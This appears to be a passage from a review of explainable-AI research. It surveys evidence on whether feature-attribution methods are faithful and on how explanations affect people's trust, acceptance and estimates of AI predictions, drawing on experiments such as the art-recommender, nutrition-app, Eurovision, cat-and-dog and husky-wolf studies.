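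Other methods respond to the model but are easy to misread. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most common ways to calculate feature weights, make the weights add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, such as the average prediction. Suppose a lender's model uses only income and predicts a 60% chance of repayment on average, but 70% for an applicant who earns £30,000. The weight for income must then be +10 percentage points. But it would be +10 whether the model's prediction rises or falls as income goes above £30,000, so the applicant can't tell from the weight whether earning more would help.

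Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general version of this. For flexible models such as neural networks, no way of reading these weights is guaranteed to beat random guessing about how the prediction would change if an input changed. Even a weight of zero does not show that the model ignores the input, so a user can't safely use it to rule out a bad basis for the prediction. The theorem concerns the worst case and does not apply to simple linear models. But they also trained neural networks on eight standard datasets and found that SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. Simpler methods sometimes did better on tables of data, though not on images. To find out how a prediction would respond, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and running the model again, as Shen would.

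More recent evidence on SHAP is mixed. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares its scores for 116 features inside a language model with the effects of altering each feature. The scores gave some idea of which features mattered most, with correlations of 0.26 and 0.28 in two versions of the test, but did not reliably show whether a feature pushed the output up or down. In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) see a recurring cycle in which researchers propose a new method and others then show that it is not consistently faithful. They find that the faithfulness of feature-importance methods varies with the task and the model, so a good result in one setting does not show that the method will be faithful in another.

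In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran the most direct test of whether explanations expose a bad basis for predictions. They deliberately built faulty models. In one case, they pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays in the pre-puberty group, one of five bone-age groups, so that the model learned to assign tagged X-rays to that group. They then compared heat maps of tagged X-rays with an ideal map that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. The faulty model's maps scored between 0.65 and 0.81, depending on the method, but maps from a sound model that ignored the tag scored between 0.46 and 0.61. A highlighted tag is therefore weaker evidence of a fault than it looks. Guided Backpropagation scored highest with both models, which might be expected if it picks out conspicuous shapes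 whatever the model has learned.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some post-hoc methods may be able to detect such faults even when nobody knows what to look for. But a method that can detect a fault helps only if people notice what it shows. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues therefore also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, whether they would recommend various dog-breed classifiers for use. Ratings ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Among people who had no warning about possible faults, the median rating for a faulty classifier was 4 without explanations and 3 with each of the three kinds tested, so explanations typically left people undecided rather than opposed to recommending it. Even among people who knew which faults to look for, only one kind of explanation lowered the median to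 2. It scored how much the classifier relied on a concept that someone had chosen in advance, such as stripes.

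## Do reasons make people more willing to accept a prediction?

Researchers began to study this question with recommender systems, programs that predict which films, books or artworks a person will like. Several early works, including a 2000 paper by Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl on explaining film recommendations, suggested that people would trust these systems more and accept more of their recommendations if they could see how the systems worked. But trust and acceptance turned out not to rise together, and explanations have sometimes increased neither.

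### An art recommender with a "why?" link

*The effects of transparency on trust...* (Cramer, Evers and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment with a program that recommended works from the Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam. Users rated artworks from one to three stars, and the program recommended others with similar properties, such as the artist, period or theme. Each of the 60 people in the analysis chose six artworks for a short presentation about their taste. One group saw only the recommendations. Another could click "why?" under each recommendation to see which properties it shared with works they had liked. A third saw a confidence score with each recommendation.

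People with the "why?" link chose more of the recommended works, a median of two out of six compared with one in the plain group. Their trust in the program was not significantly higher, with medians of 4.7 and 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 7. They were also no more willing to leave a choice to it. Cramer and colleagues asked everyone to imagine picking a free print from works they had not yet seen, either by choosing from three that the program recommended or by browsing a catalogue for two minutes. Ten of the 19 people with the link preferred the program, as did 11 of the 22 in the plain group.

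The explanations may have increased acceptance partly by improving the recommendations. Some people used them to steer the program. For example, when they saw that it was responding to their interest in Asian art, they rated some Asian works lower than they otherwise would have, so that it would recommend other things too. If this worked, they had good reason to choose more of the works it recommended.

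The comparison also slightly favours the explanations, because Cramer and colleagues left out people in the explanation group who never used the "why?" link. The group with confidence scores also had a median of two, but did not differ significantly from the plain group. With about 20 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate increase in trust.

Art recommendations are unusual in that the user decides whether they are right. Someone who likes a recommended painting loses nothing by accepting it. Accepting more diagnoses or weather forecasts, however, helps only if the extra ones are correct.

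### Does the reason need any content?

People might respond to the mere presence of a reason. In an experiment published in 1978 by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library copier. Some of the 120 people heard no reason, some heard a real one ("because I'm in a rush") and some heard an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). When the researcher wanted to copy only five pages, 60% agreed without a reason, 94% with the real reason and 93% with the empty one.

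Accepting a diagnosis means believing that it is probably right, often with much more at stake than in letting a stranger copy five pages, which is a small favor that requires no belief. Writers on explainable AI have still cited the copying result as a warning that a company could soothe users with meaningless explanations.

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried the same comparison with software. They built a mock-up of a nutrition app and asked 30 people to plan meals with it for their mother, who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives. Ten people saw no explanations. Ten saw empty ones, such as a request to enter her age, weight and height "because the algorithm takes them into account". The other ten saw real explanations of how the app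 calculated calories and nutritional values and how certain it was.

Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, compared with four of the ten people given empty explanations and four of the ten given real ones. Two people in the group without explanations said they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine of those given empty explanations and all ten of those given real ones.

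With only ten people in each of the two groups, the four who chose salad would all end up in the same group about 9% of the time even if empty explanations had no effect. The empty explanations also had some content. One included a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best possible result for the mother, so they may have been responding to the promise.

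Longer explanations with no basis in the prediction had less effect in *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023), an experiment about the Eurovision Song Contest. Eighty people read the lyrics of ten old entries, listened to 20-second clips and guessed whether each song had come first or last. They then saw the predictions of a supposed AI, which was right half the time and contradicted about half of their guesses. With each prediction, 40 of them also saw a paragraph in which ChatGPT argued for it using a randomly chosen line of the lyrics.

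People switched to a contradicting prediction only 8% of the time, whether or not they saw explanations. Ten people in the group without explanations switched at least once, compared with seven in the group with them. The group with explanations gave slightly higher trust ratings (a median of −0.22 versus −0.55 on a scale from −2 to 2). None of these differences was statistically significant, and only 31 people filled in the trust questionnaire. The group with explanations had also guessed better before seeing any predictions (70% right versus 63%), so its members may have felt less need for help.

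Many of the people who commented on the explanations found them at least somewhat plausible. Nobody pointed out that some explanations mentioned things like the singer's delivery, even though the AI supposedly knew only the artist, country and lyrics. People's reluctance to switch is therefore weak evidence that they noticed problems with the explanations, because they may just have preferred their own opinion of the song.

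### Predictions that users cannot check

*Explaining the Unexplainable* (Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues, 2024) used tasks that gave people much less to go on than they have when judging a song they've heard. The 162 participants looked at tables of measurements and judged whether a person had a high risk of stroke, whether it would rain the next day in a part of Australia, or whether water was safe to drink. Each person answered eight questions, saw a prediction after each answer and could then change their answer. The predictions came from a random classifier, and the researchers picked cases so that half the predictions were wrong.

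Some participants also saw explanations that another program built from similar cases in the data. One explanation for a low stroke risk was that 86.36% of people with similar values were also at low risk, but it didn't include the number of such people. When fewer than 60% of the similar cases supported the prediction, the program omitted the percentage and instead listed features that would supposedly have changed the prediction if their values had been different. The facts were real, but the program selected them to support whatever the random classifier had predicted.

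When the prediction contradicted their first answer, people with explanations switched to it more often. Sadeghi and colleagues report that explanations multiplied the odds of switching by 2.18 (odds ratio, 95% confidence interval 1.04 to 4.56). If 30% of people switched without explanations, for example, about 48% would switch with them. The estimate is imprecise, and the confidence interval would put that 48% anywhere from about 31% to 66%.

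The explanations raised trust too. They multiplied the odds of a higher rating for "I trust the system" by 2.68, and for letting it label the remaining cases alone by 1.98. Participants who saw explanations were also more confident in their final answers, although the system was no more accurate than chance.

Sadeghi and colleagues think earlier studies may disagree because predictions were harder to check in some than in others. People have little use for an explanation when they can easily see whether a prediction is right, but when they can't, they look for other signs that they can depend on the system. In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, for instance, participants reported ignoring the AI much more often on an easy task than on a hard one.

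Their results support this idea only in part. People who were unsure of their first answer switched far more often, but explanations did not have a significantly larger effect on them than on confident people. All three tasks were hard to check, so the experiment could not show whether the same explanations would fail on a task that was easy to check.

People may also follow a wrong prediction even when they have the information to correct it. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) asked 218 people to rate how well six applicants suited a job, from 0% to 100%. Participants saw each applicant's CV and a score from an AI system. Three of the scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. Half also saw bar charts of how five features had affected each score.

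The researchers designed the charts to help people notice the low scores. In one chart, an applicant's final grade counted strongly against them, although their CV showed that the grade was above average. But people who saw the charts kept their ratings closer to the inaccurate scores than people who saw only the scores did. When the scores were accurate, the charts made little difference.

The distance between the two ratings shows partial acceptance, which a count of accepted predictions would miss. A person who sees a score of 20% and answers 35% may have given the score some weight without accepting it. In this experiment, the additional weight went mainly to predictions that were wrong. However, all the wrong predictions were too low, and people might react differently to scores that are too high.

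### Why might a reason persuade people?

An explanation usually argues for one answer. In the Eurovision experiment, ChatGPT wrote one argument for each song winning and another for it losing, but participants saw only the one that matched the prediction. To follow an argument that a song won, a reader has to imagine it winning. This alone may make the result seem more likely, especially if the reader doesn't think of reasons the song might have lost.

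Other readers may hardly consider the argument. Sadeghi and colleagues suggest that an explanation can make a system seem sophisticated even to people who don't fully understand it. This could happen even when people read very little of the explanation, and it would account for the effect of empty explanations.

An experiment by Spillner and colleagues on whether students would graduate or drop out suggests that people may not read explanations closely. The researchers hid an instruction in one of the explanations to choose the answer that went against the prediction. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. In 45% of all cases, participants spent less than five seconds on their final decision.

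The hidden instruction probably makes people look more careless than they were. It appeared in the easiest case, where the prediction matched everyone's first answer, and people spent only about half as long on predictions that agreed with them as on those that disagreed. People who decided quickly were also no less accurate than slower ones. People seem to skim an explanation when it supports what they already think and pay more attention when it contradicts them.

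When the prediction contradicted their first answer, participants switched to it 43% of the time. Compared with no explanation, a paragraph of text multiplied the odds of switching by about 6.5 and a bar chart by about 4.9, while coloured highlights on the table had no significant effect. The text had a much weaker effect on people with experience of AI, for whom the published figures imply that it multiplied the odds by only about 1.8.

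All three formats presented feature weights, so people may respond to the form of an explanation as well as its content. Text and bar charts also took longer to read than highlights. But the text and bar chart groups were in the later round, which used a real model, while the group without explanations was in the first round, which did not. That change could account for some of the difference. The estimates are also very rough, with a confidence interval for text that runs from about 2 to 22.

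Text explanations persuaded people without experience of AI about equally well whether the prediction was right or wrong. Those who read the explanations switched to a prediction that contradicted them 77% of the time when it was right and 73% of the time when it was wrong.

### What does the explanation add to the prediction?

Most of these experiments compare people who see a prediction and an explanation with people who see only the prediction. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, instead showed the same people the prediction first and then the explanation. Their 27 participants, all master's students, solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel in a pattern, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They could revise their answer and confidence rating after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation.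 The explanation was either a paragraph by the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heat map from a model trained on such puzzles.

| | Alone | After the prediction | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

People's answers improved when they saw the prediction, but their confidence rose only when they saw the explanation, which did not improve their answers. The increase in confidence was statistically significant but small, at 0.2 points. The explanation may not have caused it, because no group answered a third time without seeing one, and people may become more confident just by thinking about the same puzzle again.

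The results also show whether explanations made people accept more predictions. Cohen and colleagues analysed 206 cases in which the AI's answer differed from the participant's first one. When the AI was right in such a case, the participant could be right only by accepting its answer. The published percentages imply that people had accepted 70 of 108 right predictions before they saw the explanation and 67 afterwards. The explanations therefore won no additional acceptance for right predictions. (The same calculation does not work for wrong predictions, because each puzzle had eight possible answers and a person could reject the AI's answer and still be wrong.)

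With only 27 people, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. But Cohen and colleagues found a similar result when they gave such puzzles to 100 people split into separate groups. People accepted right predictions about as often with explanations, heat maps or probabilities as with the prediction alone, and none of the differences was significant. Explanations may be more persuasive when the task is verbal. On logic questions from an American law school admission test, people accepted 89% of right predictions with a language model's explanation and 63% without one.

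### How large and how dependable is the effect?

A meta-analysis of 90 studies found a statistically significant but moderate positive correlation between the explainability of AI systems and people's trust in them. With that many studies, the link is unlikely to be an accident of a few small experiments. But the average can't be used to predict the effect of a particular explanation, and the finding is about trust in AI systems rather than acceptance of their predictions.

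Explanations can also reduce trust. Sadeghi and colleagues cite an experiment by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin in which explanations showed that an image classifier recognised wolves by the snow in the background. People rightly trusted the classifier less after seeing the explanations.

The prediction itself may affect trust more than the explanation does. In a 2016 study by Kizilcec, students who received lower grades than they expected from a peer assessment system trusted it less. Hunsicker and colleagues found a similar pattern with job applicants, where inaccurate scores reduced trust. In their statistical analysis, people's sense that the score was unexpected accounted for the whole effect. An explanation for an unwelcome or surprising prediction therefore has to overcome an initial loss of trust, while an explanation for an expected one may make little difference because the user already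 agrees.

Explanations affect acceptance less consistently than they affect stated trust. The effect ranges from nothing measurable, in the Eurovision and puzzle experiments, to roughly doubled odds of switching when people could not check the predictions, and even that estimate is compatible with almost no effect. The larger figures for text and bar charts come from comparing different rounds of an experiment. Designers who add explanations can reasonably expect trust ratings to rise modestly on average, but people may not accept more predictions.

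It is also rarely clear how much of any increase in acceptance is due to the explanation's content. Eiband and colleagues recommend that researchers compare real explanations with empty ones, as drug trials compare medicines with placebos. Otherwise, researchers may credit the content with an effect that any sentence containing "because" would have had.

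## What do explanations do to people's estimate of a system's accuracy?

An explanation can persuade someone to accept a prediction without changing how often they think the system is right. To measure perceived accuracy, researchers ask people to estimate the percentage of predictions the system gets right, or to forecast how it will handle new cases. Explanations have rarely improved these estimates and forecasts, and in one experiment they made the estimates worse.

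### Cats, dogs and senseless explanations

Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, showed 60 university students photographs of cats and dogs with labels that supposedly came from an image classifier but that the researchers had chosen. Each student saw 40 photographs, of which either 38 (95%) or 28 (70%) were labeled correctly. Anyone can tell a cat from a dog, so the students could see which labels were wrong. They had to say whether they agreed with each label, and by the end they had all seen how often the system was right.

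Some students saw only the labels, while others also saw transparent red boxes over the parts of the photograph that had supposedly determined the label. The boxes marked sensible parts for one group, such as the animal's eyes, ears, snout and paws, and senseless parts for another, such as background trees or a plain patch of fur. The researchers had tested the boxes on 14 people beforehand and revised or dropped any that did not clearly seem sensible or senseless.

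The researchers then measured perceived accuracy in two ways. The students first saw 50 new photographs, without labels or boxes, and predicted whether the system would classify each one correctly. If a student expected it to get 45 of the 50 right, the researchers took this as an estimate of 90%. Afterwards the students estimated the system's accuracy directly, from 0 to 100%.

The 50 forecasts are an imperfect measure of how accurate the students think the system is. A student who thinks it is right 70% of the time, but has no idea which photographs will cause errors, would get the most forecasts right by answering "correct" every time, which would make their estimate look like 100%. The students don't seem to have done this, since the share of photographs that the group without boxes expected the system to get right was close to its real accuracy.

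Students who saw senseless boxes underestimated the system's accuracy. They expected it to classify significantly fewer of the new photographs correctly than either of the other groups did. The type of explanation accounted for more than a quarter of the variation in how far students' expectations were from the truth. Students who saw senseless boxes also gave significantly lower direct estimates of the system's accuracy than students without boxes, but not significantly lower ones than students with sensible boxes. The researchers found no sign that the effect depended on whether the system was right 95% or 70% of the time.

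Sensible boxes did not raise students' estimates of the system's accuracy above those of the group without boxes. This is evidence against the idea that any plausible explanation makes a system seem more accurate, but only for a task in which people can easily spot the errors. The experiment had about 20 students for each type of explanation, so it could have missed a small increase.

Even without senseless boxes, students tended to overestimate the accuracy of the system that was right 70% of the time and underestimate the accuracy of the one that was right 95% of the time. Nourani and colleagues suggest that some students may have thought researchers wouldn't test a system that was right only 70% of the time. At 95%, there is also much more room to guess too low than too high.

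### What if a good model uses odd features?

The boxes contained no information about the system's accuracy, because each photograph had one sensible and one senseless version whether or not its label was right. The record was much better evidence. By the formula for the standard error of a proportion, 40 photographs give an estimate typically within about 7 percentage points of the true accuracy for a system that is right 70% of the time, and about 3 points for one that is right 95% of the time.

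The students had some grounds for doubt, since a classifier that relied on the background might fail in other settings. But the 50 new photographs came from the same collection as the first 40, so there was little reason to expect the system to do worse on them.

As Nourani and colleagues acknowledge, odd-looking explanations can be faithful, so they could lead people to underestimate a very good model. Suppose a model diagnoses 95% of patients correctly and a doctor diagnoses 85% correctly. If odd-looking heat maps lead the doctor to think the model is right only 80% of the time, the doctor will reasonably prefer their own diagnosis whenever the two disagree. Then 15 of every 100 patients will get a wrong diagnosis, instead of the five who would if the doctor followed the model.

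Showing only explanations that people find sensible would avoid this, but it would also hide real faults. Another option is to warn users that a good model may not work the way a person would. The skin-lesion experiment by Ventura and colleagues included such a warning, but every participant received it, so its effect is unknown.

It is also uncertain how general the underestimation is. *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2020) looked for it with a real system that answered yes-or-no questions about cooking videos, such as whether someone had cut an orange on a plate. In the groups that saw its answers, 118 online workers went through 20 questions, of which the system got 16 right. One group saw only the answers. Another also saw real explanations, which marked the relevant parts of the video and listed the actions and objects the system had detected.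 A third saw the answers with explanations taken from other questions, which did not fit. Participants learned the correct answer after each question.

The researchers expected the mismatched explanations to make the system seem less accurate, as the senseless boxes had. But the groups did not differ significantly, either in how often they expected the system to be right on 20 new questions or in their direct estimates of its accuracy. They were also about equally good at predicting its answers. Each group had about 40 people, twice as many as saw each type of explanation in the experiment with cats and dogs, so a lack of participants does not obviously explain the different result.

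People who saw the mismatched explanations did agree with the system less often than the other groups. They may have doubted individual answers without changing their view of the system as a whole. Being told the correct answer after every question may also have made the system's record harder to ignore. The experiment did not test either possibility. The 2019 result shows that senseless explanations can lower perceived accuracy, but not that they usually do.

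### First impressions

People can also form different estimates because they saw a system's errors at different times. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, asked students to check whether kitchen staff were following a set of rules, such as "Carrots are only cut on rectangular cutting boards". The students used a program that searched 30 cooking videos for actions and objects. Four of the rules involved things the program recognised well, like carrots, and four involved things it recognised badly, like pineapples. Some students started with the program's strengths and others with its weaknesses. About half of each group saw explanations for the search results.

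Afterwards, 110 students estimated how accurately the program detected various items. Compared with students who had started with its strengths, those who had started with its weaknesses significantly underestimated its accuracy on the items it recognised well, and were less sure of these estimates. For the items it recognised badly, the order made no significant difference.

Explanations did not significantly change students' estimates of the program's accuracy. The researchers had hoped that explanations would reduce the effect of first impressions on students' reliance on the program, but they found no sign of this in the students' errors on the kitchen rules either. Students who saw the program's weaknesses first made fewer of these errors, whether or not they saw explanations.

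The students with the better idea of the program's strengths therefore made more mistakes with it. Nourani and colleagues think that seeing the program do well at first led these students to rely on it too much, while students who saw its weaknesses early relied more on themselves. People can correctly judge what a system does well and still accept its errors elsewhere. A designer deciding which examples users see first may have to choose between giving them a better idea of the system's strengths and helping them make fewer mistakes with it.

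### Estimates without knowing the right answers

Unlike the people in the cat-and-dog experiment, someone who photographs a mole with a medical app usually can't tell whether the prediction is right. Ventura and colleagues studied this situation with 418 UK adults, selected to resemble the population in sex, age and region. Each person saw 15 skin lesions with the model's melanoma score and a heat map. There was also a reliability score, based on how similar the photograph was to the examples the model had learned from. Participants did not find out which predictions were right.

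For each lesion, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the prediction and how trustworthy and accurate they thought it was. The 10% who estimated accuracy best could earn a £1.50 bonus.

The researchers also varied how they introduced the system. One group saw no example predictions, a second saw two high-confidence predictions, a third saw two low-confidence ones, and a fourth saw one of each. The fifth group also saw one of each and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of the same lesion could greatly change the prediction and the heat map.

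People distinguished little between the questions about accuracy, trust and trustworthiness. Accuracy estimates averaged 72% and trust ratings 70%. The two correlated at 0.87, so one accounts for about three quarters of the variation in the other. Ratings of trustworthiness correlated at 0.91 with accuracy estimates and at 0.93 with trust.

On average, people's estimates were close to the share of correct predictions they had seen, and in four of the five groups the difference was not statistically significant. But the researchers suspect that the average estimate of 72% matched that share by coincidence. People also did not just repeat the overall accuracy figure from the introduction.

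Ventura and colleagues expected the group that learned about the limitation to be the best calibrated. This group estimated the model's accuracy about 6 percentage points higher than the group that saw no examples, even after the researchers accounted for people's knowledge and general willingness to trust AI. Hearing about a weakness did not make people think worse of the model. But the warning itself may not have raised their estimates, because this group also saw two examples, and its estimates were not significantly higher than those of the group that saw one example of each kind without the warning.

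It is less clear whether the disclosure improved calibration. The researchers compared estimates with six measures of the model's performance, such as its accuracy and the share of melanomas it found. The two groups' calibration differed significantly on four measures, but the researchers call the differences inconsistent.

The choice of cases mattered more than the introduction. The researchers divided the lesions into five sets of 15, with the model performing better on some sets than others, and showed each person one set. The set accounted for about 7% of the variation in people's accuracy estimates, but for an average of 33% of the variation in how far those estimates were from the model's performance. Ventura and colleagues think this suggests that people noticed differences in the quality of the predictions.

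A less flattering explanation is that people's calibration depended a good deal on whether their set happened to suit an estimate of around 70%. Suppose everyone had answered 72% regardless of what they saw. People whose set had 11 right predictions out of 15 (73%) would have been almost exactly right, and people whose set had eight (53%) would have been 19 points too high. The set would then account for all of the variation in people's errors and none of the variation in their estimates. The real figures are less extreme, but they seem to fit this explanation.

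The researchers also expected calibration to improve over the 15 cases but found no evidence that it did. Trust fell slightly as people went on, but this trend was no longer significant once the analysis included the introductions. Modeling changes in calibration directly did not produce reliable results, so the experiment can't rule out some improvement, though people had little to learn from without feedback.

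All five groups saw the heat maps, so the experiment can't isolate their effect. But seeing a score, a reliability score and a heat map for 15 cases was not enough to give people well-calibrated estimates of the system's accuracy.

People sometimes notice errors without feedback if they have other information about the case. In Hunsicker and colleagues' experiment on job applicants, participants could compare the system's scores with the applicants' CVs. After each set of three applicants, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the system's outputs were accurate. The average was 2.72 after accurate scores and 2.51 after scores that were much too low. The difference is statistically significant but very small for such large errors.

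Participants' own ratings of the applicants were a better sign that they had noticed a difference in accuracy. On average, these ratings were about 15 points away from the accurate scores and about 27 points from the inaccurate ones. A general question about accuracy may therefore miss doubts that show up in people's decisions.

Half of the participants saw bar charts, which made them feel that they understood the system better (an average of 3.04, compared with 2.58 without the charts) but did not significantly change how competent they thought it was. When a score was too low, the researchers had also shifted its chart downwards, so the explanation was wrong whenever the score was. The experiment therefore can't show how people would react if only the score or only the explanation were wrong.

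Biran and McKeown (2017) found more encouraging results in *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions*. Their method generates written explanations of predictions for people without training in machine learning, using knowledge of the subject and of how people reason about it. In an experiment with stock price predictions, these explanations significantly helped people judge correctly whether predictions were accurate, and people were also more satisfied with the explanations.

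Someone who can judge individual predictions can also estimate a system's overall accuracy by counting. Suppose a system is right about 60 of 100 stocks, and a user correctly classifies 90% of both the right and the wrong predictions. The user will believe 54 of the right predictions and 4 of the wrong ones, which gives an estimate of 58%. But Biran and McKeown's result concerns judgments of individual predictions, so it is only indirect evidence that explanations can improve estimates of overall accuracy. Reasons based on knowledge of the subject may have helped because people could compare them with what they already knew, which is difficult with a heat map of a skin lesion.

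### Can explanations help people forecast a system's outputs?

An explanation might also teach people how a system behaves, so that they can predict its output for a new case. Researchers call a model simulatable if people can do this. People who also knew the right answer could then tell in advance whether the system would make a mistake.

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested whether explanations help people predict a model's output. One model classified extracts from film reviews as positive or negative, and another used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The 32 participants were students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. In one kind of test, they studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then guessed what it would predict for 16 or 32 new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples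 with explanations added and guessed again.

In the other kind of test, participants saw a case and the model's prediction, then guessed what the model would predict after a change to the case, such as replacing some words in a review. They did this first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one.

These tests were stricter than earlier ones in two ways. Participants never saw an explanation of the case they had to forecast, because explanations often reveal the prediction. Hase and Bansal also balanced the model's right and wrong predictions, so that participants couldn't do well just by working out the right answer and assuming the model would give it too.

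They compared four kinds of explanation and a combination of all four. LIME gives feature weights from a simple model that approximates the original one near a particular case. Anchor gives rules, such as a few words that almost guarantee a positive prediction. The prototype method shows a similar case, and the decision boundary method shows changes that would reverse the prediction. The table shows how many percentage points the share of correct forecasts changed after people saw the explanations.

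| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | New cases | Altered cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four together | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two figures in bold are statistically significant. The last two columns regroup the same forecasts by kind of test instead of by subject. Before seeing explanations, people correctly forecast about 71% of the predictions on income records and 63% of those on altered cases. The gain from LIME on income records could plausibly be from 2 to 20 points, and the gain from prototypes on altered cases from 1 to 18.

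Even these two gains are uncertain. If none of the explanations worked, about one of the table's 20 comparisons would still look significant at the usual threshold. Everyone also made the forecasts without explanations first, so practice could account for part of any improvement. But each method had only a few participants, so some of the smaller gains could be real.

Participants also rated how well each explanation showed why the model made its prediction. These ratings did not predict how much explanations helped them with altered cases. People rated the combination of all four methods among the best, but it did not clearly improve their forecasts.

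The poor results might be due to unfaithful explanations, since LIME and Anchor only approximate the model. Schuff and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiment on perceived predictability. Their program judged whether a restaurant review was positive by looking up a score for each word and adding the scores, so a heat map or bar chart of the words' importance showed what the program actually used. Participants saw 20 reviews, half of which the program had classified wrongly. For example, it handled negation badly and classified "Wasn't good..." as positive.

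Participants then forecast how the program would classify new sentences. Those who had seen heat maps or bar charts did not do significantly better than those who had seen only the predictions. Some participants could also type in their own sentences and see how the program classified them, but this had no significant effect on forecasts either. An explanation can therefore be faithful to the program without helping people forecast its output. The displays did not distinguish words that counted for a positive review from words that counted against it, so people may have found it hard to work out the program's rule.

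People who saw heat maps found the program more predictable than people who saw bar charts, although both showed the same information. Schuff and colleagues also made some versions of the program less consistent by adding random noise to the word scores. People made worse forecasts of these versions but did not find them less predictable. The researchers suggest that people may have relied on their own reading of the reviews and mistaken this for an understanding of the program.

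The students who searched cooking videos were similarly overconfident. Nourani and colleagues asked them to forecast whether the program would match particular video frames to a search. Students were right about 60% of the time with or without explanations, compared with 50% for guessing. But those who had seen explanations were significantly more confident in their forecasts.

In Schuff and colleagues' experiment, people who trusted the program more were worse at forecasting what it would do. They may have expected it to classify each new sentence correctly, which would be a poor strategy because it had got half of the examples wrong. Heat maps lowered trust compared with no explanation, which was appropriate for such an inaccurate program, but the people who saw them were no better at forecasting.

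## Do explanations help people tell right predictions from wrong ones?

A user who knows how often a system is right still has to decide which of its predictions to accept. Explanations help with this only if they increase discrimination, the gap between people's acceptance rates for right and wrong predictions. The best-known result in favour of explanations is from 2016, but most later experiments have found that explanations make people accept more predictions, both right and wrong, or make no clear difference.

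### How LIME explains a prediction

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, one of the methods that Hase and Bansal later tested. LIME can explain any model because it doesn't need to look inside it. It runs the model on many altered copies of one case and summarises how the output changes. For a text, it works like this:

1. Make thousands of copies of the text, each with some words removed at random.
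2. Run the model on every copy and record the probability it gives to the label.
3. Give each copy a weight that depends on how similar it is to the original text.
4. Find the simple formula that best reproduces the recorded probabilities, using only a few words (ten, for instance).

For an image, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of removing words. The formula starts from a base value and adds a fixed amount for each chosen word that is present. LIME picks the amounts that minimise this total over all the copies:

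sum of [similarity × (model's probability − formula's probability)²]

Copies that most resemble the original get the most weight, so the formula has to match the model only on texts similar to the original. It may be badly wrong on other texts.

Suppose a classifier gives a message a 90% probability of being about atheism rather than Christianity. (These figures are invented.) The probability drops to 40% without the word "Posting", to 88% without "God" and to 38% without either. A formula that starts at 38 and adds 50 for "Posting" and 2 for "God" fits all four results. LIME would show the 50 and the 2 as the weights of the two words, and the reader would see that the prediction depends almost entirely on a word that has nothing to do with religion.

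Ribeiro and colleagues found a real classifier that relied on misleading words. It was trained on messages from online discussion groups and classified 94% of the messages held back for testing correctly. One of the misleading words was "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. On a new collection of religious and atheist websites, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%. A second version, trained without many of the misleading words, scored lower on the held-back messages (88.6%) but higher on the websites (69.0%). Online workers who compared explanations from both versions were good at identifying the second as the one that would do better in the real world, even though the first had the higher test score.

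### Huskies, wolves and snow

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning saw ten predictions from a classifier that labeled photographs as huskies or wolves. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier had called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered again.

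| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some students may have changed their answers just from looking again. That is unlikely to account for all of the change, since 13 more students mentioned the snow after seeing the explanations. The experiment also didn't include a good classifier, so it can't show whether explanations would have reduced people's trust in a sound model.

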